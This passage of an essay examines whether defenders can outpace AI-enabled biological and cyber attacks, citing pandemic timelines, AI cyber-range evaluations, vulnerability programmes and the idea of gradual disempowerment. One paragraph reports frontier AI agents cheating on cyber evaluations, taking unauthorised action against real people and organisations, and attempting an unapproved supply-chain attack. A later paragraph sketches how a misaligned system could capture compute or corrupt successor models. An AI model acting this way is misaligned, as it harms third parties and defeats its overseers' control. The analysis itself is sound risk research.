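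Nielsen illustrates this with a planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them might be able to start a magnesium fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a long, safe history could end with a discovery. The historical record is good evidence about what people could do with the knowledge they had, but much weaker evidence about what they could do with the help of a superintelligent scientist.

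### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He thinks that stopping technological development is unrealistic and that changing people's motives would give only partial protection. That leaves much more effective policing within states and much stronger governance between them.

Bostrom imagines an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officials investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Global governance would deal with states. For example, a world authority could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure they did not build new ones.

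The main objection is that a regime able to watch everyone and overrule every state might hold power permanently, which could be the kind of catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He leaves open whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. One of his suggestions is to build the surveillance system in advance but barely use it, and to require the consent of several independent parties before anyone can use it, though a later government might remove those safeguards.

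In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues for a narrower form of monitoring, in which AI companies would check who their customers are and investigate suspicious use as well as refusing harmful requests. Someone who needs to get around a refusal only once would have to avoid detection on every request. Such monitoring is far less intrusive than putting a camera on everyone, though Barak recognises that it still conflicts with privacy. It also does not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

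### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones without concentrating power in a central authority. He treats a defensive advantage as something people have to build, whereas many people with low estimates of AI existential risk assume it will exist.

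Nielsen notes that this has much in common with Bostrom's older principle of differential technological development. Bostrom's examples of protective work include better air filters, public health services and systems for detecting outbreaks. Even if every possible technology will eventually exist, the order in which they arrive matters. For example, a vaccine that is ready before the virus can prevent a pandemic, but a year's delay may make it too late for millions of people.

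The main difficulty is getting anyone to pay for this kind of safety. A company that cleans the air in a railway station protects passengers who pay it nothing, as well as everyone those passengers would have infected. Markets therefore provide too little of it, and Nielsen says neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved the problem. Nielsen suggests, among other things, an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, which would make companies pay for the risks they impose on others.

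Protective technology can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which defenders can use to repair programs and criminals to break into them. The report warns that work on defensive AI could shift the offence-defence balance unpredictably. Even a purely defensive system can be destabilising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a nuclear state with truly effective missile defence could attack first without fear of retaliation.

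Defensive acceleration also requires that a defence be possible. Bostrom notes that in some areas destruction might keep the advantage even after technology has advanced as far as it can. If a city-destroying bomb could be made from glass, metal and a battery, better protective technology might help very little, and people would have to rely on stopping the bomb-makers.

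## Biological attack and defence

Critics of the defence argument cite engineered disease more often than any other threat. Unlike a bomb, a pathogen (a virus or organism that causes disease) multiplies inside its victims. Defenders may need months to catch up even if they have far more money and computing power than the attackers.

### A virus spreads while people make a vaccine

A contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it, but a vaccine reaches only the people who receive a dose. Researchers have to identify the pathogen, then design and test a vaccine. Factories then have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to administer them. The table shows how long this took for COVID-19.

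| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design of a vaccine | 2 |
| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic, with over 118,000 cases in 114 countries | 60 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine in a trial | 65 |
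| 8 December | Britain gives the first Pfizer-BioNTech dose outside a trial | 332 |

Even a superintelligent system that could design a vaccine in a second would have saved very little of those 332 days, because most of them went on trials, production and approval. AI might shorten some of these steps, for instance by picking the best candidate at the start, but trials would still take time because volunteers have to develop immunity and encounter the virus.

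Official counts of COVID-19 deaths had passed 1.5 million by 8 December 2020, when vaccine delivery had only just begun. At the end of 2021, about nine in ten people in low-income countries had not received a dose.

An epidemic that doubled every five days would grow from one case to more than eight billion in 33 doublings, or 165 days. Real epidemics slow long before that, as people become immune or avoid one another, but early on, a five-day delay in responding doubles the number of cases. This is the reasoning behind the 100 Days Mission, a goal that the G7 countries backed in 2021 of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. For COVID-19, that would have meant late April 2020, when the official death toll was still below 200,000. Making enough vaccine and giving it to everyone would still have taken many more months.

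Defenders can sometimes stop an outbreak without a vaccine. Governments ended the SARS outbreak of 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after about 8,000 cases. The same methods failed to contain COVID-19 in most countries.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite one study which suggests that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Casey Aveggio and colleagues wrote that study for RAND, an American research organisation, in 2025. Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises its argument, which lists four advantages for attackers:

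- Pathogens multiply quickly, while vaccines and drugs take a long time to develop and distribute.
- An attack might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions.
- Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, whereas one failure by the defenders could lead to a global catastrophe.

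Defenders have better funding and facilities, and they can work in the open. Turner warns that this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

The points about speed and cost are the strongest. Most of the 1,500 pathogens could not cause a pandemic, let alone extinction, and defenders who fail to prevent an outbreak can still contain it, as they did with SARS. Attackers who keep trying also risk arrest. The list explains well why attack is easier, but it doesn't measure how much easier.

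*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), claims more broadly that AI is often "offense dominant". In biology, they expect cures for engineered pathogens to lag behind the pathogens themselves, and they note that many viruses still have no cure. They conclude that governments must restrict access to AI systems that could engineer weapons of mass destruction. However, they compare attacks with cures, and many useful defences against disease are not cures.

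A technology that improves attack and defence equally can still favour attackers. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, gives the example of AI that designs proteins. It might improve a vaccine and a pathogen by the same amount, but only the pathogen would spread by itself. Moulange thinks forensic tools that trace an engineered pathogen to its maker favour defence, because attackers who expect to be caught may hold back. Like other deterrents, this deters only attackers with something to lose.

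### Does AI help untrained people in the laboratory?

AI could increase the attackers' advantage by giving more people the necessary skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to learn standard skills, including how to produce a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written procedures.

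An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6 per cent). AI seemed to help with growing cells, which 69 per cent of the AI group managed compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both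 groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. So few people finished the core tasks that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. A real project would also be harder than the trial, because it would require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. On the other hand, the newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, and a determined person could practise for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

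AI helped far more with tasks on a computer than in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology problems, the average score was 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. The contrast suggests that AI provides knowledge more easily than hands-on skill, which was much of what Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

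Bengio and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and one trial found that AI gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. A trial with undergraduates is weak evidence about a trained team, and even weaker evidence about a misaligned AI that could hire experts or operate laboratory robots.

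Companies can put safeguards on their own chatbots, but much specialised biological software has none. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found safeguards on only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal to restrict the most dangerous datasets to legitimate scientists, though restrictions could slow useful research.

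These trials measure how much AI helps people standing in for attackers. Moulange wants similar trials with professional defenders, who sometimes have worse access to AI than the public. Until somebody runs them, nobody can say whether AI is raising or lowering the required defence ratio in biology.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

Some defences work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading. A mask filters an engineered virus the same way it filters a natural one. Such defences largely remove the advantage attackers get from having 1,500 pathogens to choose from.

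**Protective masks.** A close-fitting N95 mask must block at least 95 per cent of test particles under American standards. The effect on a population is much smaller if people don't wear masks or wear poor ones. Abaluck and colleagues gave out free cloth and surgical masks in a trial across 600 Bangladeshi villages during the pandemic. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed cases with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. Reusable masks with replaceable filters protect better and cost a few tens of dollars, so supplying 10 million essential workers at 30 dollars each would cost 300 million dollars. Hospitals ran short of masks in 2020, which shows why they should be bought before an outbreak.

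**Air filtration.** In a room with well-mixed air, the average concentration of infectious particles is inversely proportional to the rate at which ventilation and filters remove them. Raising that rate from two to six room volumes an hour therefore cuts the concentration to a third. Portable filters cost a few hundred dollars or less, but they do little to protect two people talking face to face. The evidence that filters clean the air is also much better than the evidence that they prevent infections.

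Far-ultraviolet lamps, which emit light at about 222 nanometres, can be used to kill microbes in occupied rooms because the light barely penetrates skin. In a room-sized chamber, Eadie and colleagues found that the lamps removed about 98 per cent of airborne bacteria within five minutes. The lamps produce some ozone, so rooms still need ventilation. Few buildings have them, and it is not yet clear how much they reduce infections in ordinary use.

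Laboratories can detect an outbreak from sewage before many people see a doctor. The United States began a national wastewater monitoring programme for COVID-19 in 2020. Most programmes test for particular known pathogens. Detecting an unknown one requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which is more expensive and much less common. Monitoring does not itself prevent infection, but governments can use it to decide when to hand out masks.

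**DNA synthesis screening.** Companies that make DNA to order can try to prevent attacks by checking requests for dangerous sequences and verifying who their customers are. Many suppliers screen orders, but not all do. Screening doesn't require knowing in advance what an attacker will release, only recognising that a sequence is dangerous. The research summary *Bioweapons* describes Microsoft research in which AI-designed variants of toxins got past commercial screening systems until the companies behind those systems updated them.

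Together, these measures can shrink an epidemic even if each is imperfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and that masks cut transmission by 40 per cent, cleaner air by another 40 per cent and fewer meetings by 20 per cent. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.86, new cases, and the epidemic shrinks. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures still leave about 2.9 new cases for each existing one, and the epidemic keeps growing.

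Even then, partial protection from the measures can help a great deal by allowing more time for a vaccine. As an illustration, if they lengthened the doubling time from five days to 20, cases would multiply 32-fold over 100 days of exponential growth instead of about a million-fold.

*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who accepts that attack has the advantage in biology but thinks it "conceivable" that technology could reverse this. Cheap air cleaning in most buildings could plausibly do so. It would help much less against a pathogen that multiplies and persists in the environment, the hardest scenario in a RAND report on civilian biodefence, because people cannot clean the air in every field and forest.

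### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have warned that mirror bacteria could pose a threat of this kind. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses one form, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), published in *Science*, warned that mirror organisms could be extremely dangerous and recommended that nobody create them. The 38 scientists who wrote it included two Nobel laureates and several people who had worked towards making mirror life.

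Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. They also cut up bacterial proteins with enzymes, which might not grip mirror-image proteins. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could therefore resist many human immune mechanisms.

Other animals and plants defend themselves in similar ways. According to McCarty and Moorhouse in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, a technical report published with the warning says that mirror bacteria could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction". The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria.

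The danger to crops matters for estimates of extinction because the remote villagers whom some forecasters expect to survive any catastrophe also need plants and animals. A drug might save infected patients, but nobody could treat all the world's crops, let alone its wild plants and insects.

The case is still very uncertain. Mirror bacteria might grow poorly, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that their lack of predators might let them spread anyway. Some immune defences might still work against them. Testing this directly would require making mirror bacteria, which the scientists want nobody to do.

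Nobody can create mirror life yet. Two scientists in Think Global Health think it could be possible in 10 to 30 years. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak says in *The story of mirror life* (2025) that it is probably quite a long way off, and the article gives a range of 10 to 50 years. Katarzyna Adamala is more confident that it can be done. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, she says it does not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen and she could list the remaining steps. These estimates may be too long if AI speeds up laboratory work, although designing an experiment faster doesn't make cells grow faster.

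Since the warning, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies have held discussions about the risks. The scientists behind the warning told The Biologist that they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. Some want more than voluntary restraint and are campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

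It is hard to decide what to ban, because a ban on everything related to mirror life would stop useful work. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) notes that individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists might now be able to detect mirror organisms. That would help people find an outbreak, but they would still need a way to stop it.

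Mirror bacteria show that there may be no good defence against some organisms once they are loose, however many experts the defenders employ. But mirror bacteria are not a proven example of the cheap, easily used technology in the vulnerable world hypothesis. They are far beyond what an amateur could make, and the early warning gives governments a chance to act before anyone can make them.

### Money, experts and time

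Turner's figures imply a required defence ratio of at least several thousand by cost, similar to the one in the earlier vaccine example. Barak and Greenblatt's ratios were much lower, but they counted experts rather than dollars. Either measure is a weak guide to the outcome here, because trials and production take time even when defenders have plenty of money and experts.

Preparation can lower the ratio. A stock of masks costs the same whether attackers have one pathogen or 20, and air filters also reduce ordinary colds and influenza. Defenders who wait until an attack begins must pay for a new vaccine while the disease spreads, and may need another for the next attack.

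The best AI models' lead over open-weight models is too short for defenders to develop a vaccine and deliver it to everyone. Even meeting the 100-day goal for developing a vaccine would leave at most a few months of that lead for making and delivering doses. Defenders would also have to know which pathogen to prepare for, and they could learn that an AI model can help design pathogens without knowing which one an attacker will choose. The lead would be more useful for handing out masks that governments already have, or for restricting access to materials and dangerous software.

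Biology therefore gives little support to the idea that people will be safe as long as there is more aligned AI than misaligned AI. A low estimate of the probability of extinction from an ordinary pandemic can still be reasonable, because some people would probably avoid infection or survive it. That reason is much weaker for an organism that also destroys crops and wild ecosystems, and protection against such an organism depends mostly on nobody making it.

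## Cyber attack and defence

Software flaws are cheaper to fix than diseases are to cure, because once a programmer has written a fix, copying it to a billion computers costs almost nothing. AI systems already attack and defend computer networks, so there is evidence about whether defenders with good AI can stay ahead of attackers.

### Why software may favour defence in the long run

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, once developers have fixed every flaw in a program that doesn't change, attackers can't exploit it, however capable their AI is.

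Developers can also search for flaws first, because they have the source code and can run an AI model over it before release, when attackers have nothing to examine. Suppose a new version contains 100 flaws and the developer's model finds 95. An attacker with the same model will mostly look for flaws that have already been fixed. The other five become a danger when somebody gets a better model, so developers have to keep searching old programs as AI improves.

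For some kinds of flaw, developers can go further and prove mathematically that a program contains none.

Lohn collected nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one. Several of the defensive arguments concern networks more than code. Defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it. An attacker has to get past every barrier, which takes time, and defenders can prepare to recover from attacks that get through. AI could help most in small organisations, where defenders are weakest because there is no money for large security teams.

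### Why it may favour attack for now

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 200 computers connected to the internet, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of having a usable flaw. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 87 per cent. If the company cuts the chance for each computer to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one is flawed is still 18 per cent. Once inside the network, the attacker may be at a disadvantage, because they have to get past the remaining barriers without being noticed.

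Patches also reach computers late. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack. The attack began 59 days later and infected more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

AI can make this delay more dangerous even if it helps both sides. Attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Suppose they need 20 days to turn the repair into an attack, and users take 30 days to install the repair. Users are then exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and installation takes just as long, users are exposed for 29 days. The attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox's security fixes, described earlier, suggest that this is already happening. Finding flaws faster does not shorten the delay, because it comes after developers have repaired them.

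Some systems are never patched, for example because a hospital scanner's maker has gone out of business or a factory cannot stop a machine long enough to update it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

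Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. Lohn lists defenders' greater need for reliability and heavier bureaucracy among the arguments that AI favours attackers. A hospital cannot let an AI agent rearrange its network during an operation, while a criminal can let one try almost anything. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also said in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

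Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these arguments, weaken others and leave some unchanged, and gives no overall verdict.

### AI attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and AISI built a route for attackers into it. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

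A later version of Mythos Preview did better, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The NCSC helped review the design. This time AISI planted no route, so the models had to find their own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

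| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Both models did original security research and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

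The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.
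- AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might achieve more with a larger budget or a skilled human partner.

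The second condition matters most for the defence argument. The test shows that strong AI can overcome a carefully built network that nobody is actively defending, but not what would happen if an equally strong AI were watching the network and could disconnect machines.

Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither completed any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

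AI cyber capability has progressed faster than AISI expected. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months. At the newer rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year instead of less than threefold. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, developers may find it hard to improve a model's programming without also improving its ability to carry out cyber attacks.

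The tests also produced evidence about alignment, showing that some of the systems best able to defend networks do not reliably follow instructions. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. During another routine test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unapproved attack through the software supply chain.

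### Attacks on real organisations

By early autumn, real attacks had not risen as quickly as the test scores. Martin reported in September that software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates for months, without a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

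Three weeks later the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed their lower cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Martin (2026) noted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses was new.

Attackers still rely on mistakes that defenders know how to avoid, which optimists can cite in their favour. But some organisations have always made such mistakes anyway, and AI makes those organisations easier to find. Some of the rise may also come from existing criminals changing their tools, so it does not measure the growth in total damage.

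### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the best test so far of giving defenders a head start. About 50 organisations received early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000, according to Davison (2026) in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers.

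The security company VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's public record of these findings. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures come from VulnCheck (2026), *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*.

| | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
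| Findings in the public record | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Fewer than 1 per cent of all findings were marked as fixed.

That percentage overstates the failure. Most of the findings were not yet in the public record, and maintainers cannot repair a flaw they haven't been told about. Anthropic also updates the record irregularly, and left it unchanged from late May until about the start of September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the figures cover only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw it finds in its own products, outsiders cannot count it.

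Even so, repair is much slower than discovery. Maintainers have to check each report, and some reports are wrong or unimportant. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that experts regard repair as the bottleneck, even as Anthropic gives more defenders access to its AI.

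If the duplicates are flaws that someone else had already reported, then different searchers are finding many of the same flaws, and this overlap helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

Defenders can lose their early lead while thousands of reports are still waiting in the backlog. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated, they would have reached the April level of Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI cautions that its estimate of the gap does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

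Project Glasswing also shows a weakness in measuring defence by compute. The defenders had one of the best models in the world before the public did. More compute would have helped them find more flaws, without giving volunteer maintainers more time to fix them. AI can write repairs too, but somebody still has to check that each repair works and doesn't break anything else.

### Proving that software is safe

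Formal verification proves that a program has a certain property for every permitted input, which avoids the search for individual flaws. It used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

AI may be well suited to writing proofs because a wrong proof does no harm. A small, trusted program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, as Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025). This is unusually helpful for defence because developers can use proofs from a model they do not trust, even a misaligned one, as long as the checker is sound.

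In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit flaws. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and repaired hundreds of previously unnoticed flaws in the process.

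The guarantees apply only to 239 test programs built from the 123 libraries, and only to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. They don't rule out other faults, such as sending a customer's records to the wrong person.

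Program size also limits formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as the safer targets for verification projects; the Linux kernel has tens of millions. The essay also recommends other defences that work sooner and on larger programs.

Proving that code is correct does not stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin. These methods would also have worked on systems running verified code.

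### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would put an AI defender on a network like Zero Energy. AISI said in April that it planned tests with active monitoring and real-time response, but the Zero Energy tests still had no responders. Researchers could give the attacking model a fixed budget and increase the defender's budget until attacks almost always failed. That would measure the required defence ratio for one network, which nobody has done for advanced AI.

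The ratio would still depend on how often attackers strike, because a defender has to keep its defences running all year. Suppose an AI guard costs 10 dollars a day, or 3,650 dollars a year. If each attack costs the attacker 168 dollars, a company attacked once a year spends about 22 times as much as its attacker, while a company attacked 22 times spends about the same as its attackers. A defence shared by many companies could be much cheaper for each.

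Researchers also need better data on delays. For each serious flaw, they would record when somebody found it, when the maintainer learned of it, when a patch came out, when most users had installed it and when the first attack occurred. Counts of flaws found and fixed omit the last two. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Attackers would gain much less from reading published patches if most critical systems met that target, but better discovery tools could leave defenders worse off if the typical delay remained several weeks.

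### From a lost network to an existential catastrophe

Defenders can recover from losing a cyber conflict. Lohn reports that many scholars consider the effects of past cyberattacks small and reversible, though this may understate the value of the information attackers collect. In 2017 the NotPetya attack crippled the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. People can also disconnect machines, restore backups and work on paper for a while.

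To cause an existential catastrophe, an attacker would have to use control of computers to do something people could not undo. One possibility is to attack the systems that keep people alive. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. Months without electricity would stop water pumps and food deliveries and could kill millions. But the attacker would need to cause lasting physical damage in nearly every country to threaten humanity's survival.

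A cyberattack could also lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could create enough confusion to hide what states were doing, or reveal the nuclear submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on for retaliation. A government that feared losing its weapons might use them first. An attacker could also break into the computer systems of a laboratory or DNA supplier to get help with an engineered disease. In each case, people would have other chances to stop the attack at later stages.

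The more direct danger is that a misaligned system takes over computers that run other AI. In the earlier example, where misaligned systems had 2 per cent of all compute, the defenders had an advantage of 4.9 to 1. If the misaligned systems captured 5 per cent of the aligned compute, that advantage would fall to about 1.3 to 1, because each captured computer moves from the defenders' side to the attackers'. A system that broke into a developer's training computers might do even more damage by altering the next generation of models so that they all shared its aims.

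Easy cyberattacks could also help people stop a dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, including cyberattacks on data centres. Governments could use the same methods against a misaligned system if they found it in time and it still depended on computers they could reach. But sabotage could just as easily disable aligned systems meant to protect people.

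## Could humanity lose control without being attacked?

Defeating misaligned AI would not prevent people from losing control of their future in other ways. Institutions might stop needing them, a few leaders might use obedient AI to take power, or the systems that protect everyone might be impossible to remove. The defence argument leaves out these possibilities because it is based on the assumption that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only through an attack.

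### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well mainly because these institutions need people. Governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need them to do the work and buy the products. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

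AI could end this dependence in steps:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster. Those that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink, and governments come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of people's work.
3. Governments use AI for administration, policing and war, partly to keep up with rival states. They no longer need officials and soldiers who might refuse an order.
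4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
5. People can still vote, but they have little power to make governments or companies act in their interests.

Every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks throughout. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems is not enough.

The closest existing parallel is a state that gets most of its revenue from oil. Its government needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. This doesn't always happen. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But a state with advanced AI might not even need people in its security forces, as oil states still do.

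People might not notice that they were losing control, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows 50-fold while the share that people control falls from 100 to 4 per cent. They would then have twice as much as before but no control over the other 96 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the human share then fell to 1 per cent, people would have half as much as they started with, and they might have to outbid data centres for land and electricity. In the worst case, absolute disempowerment, they would be unable to meet their basic needs.

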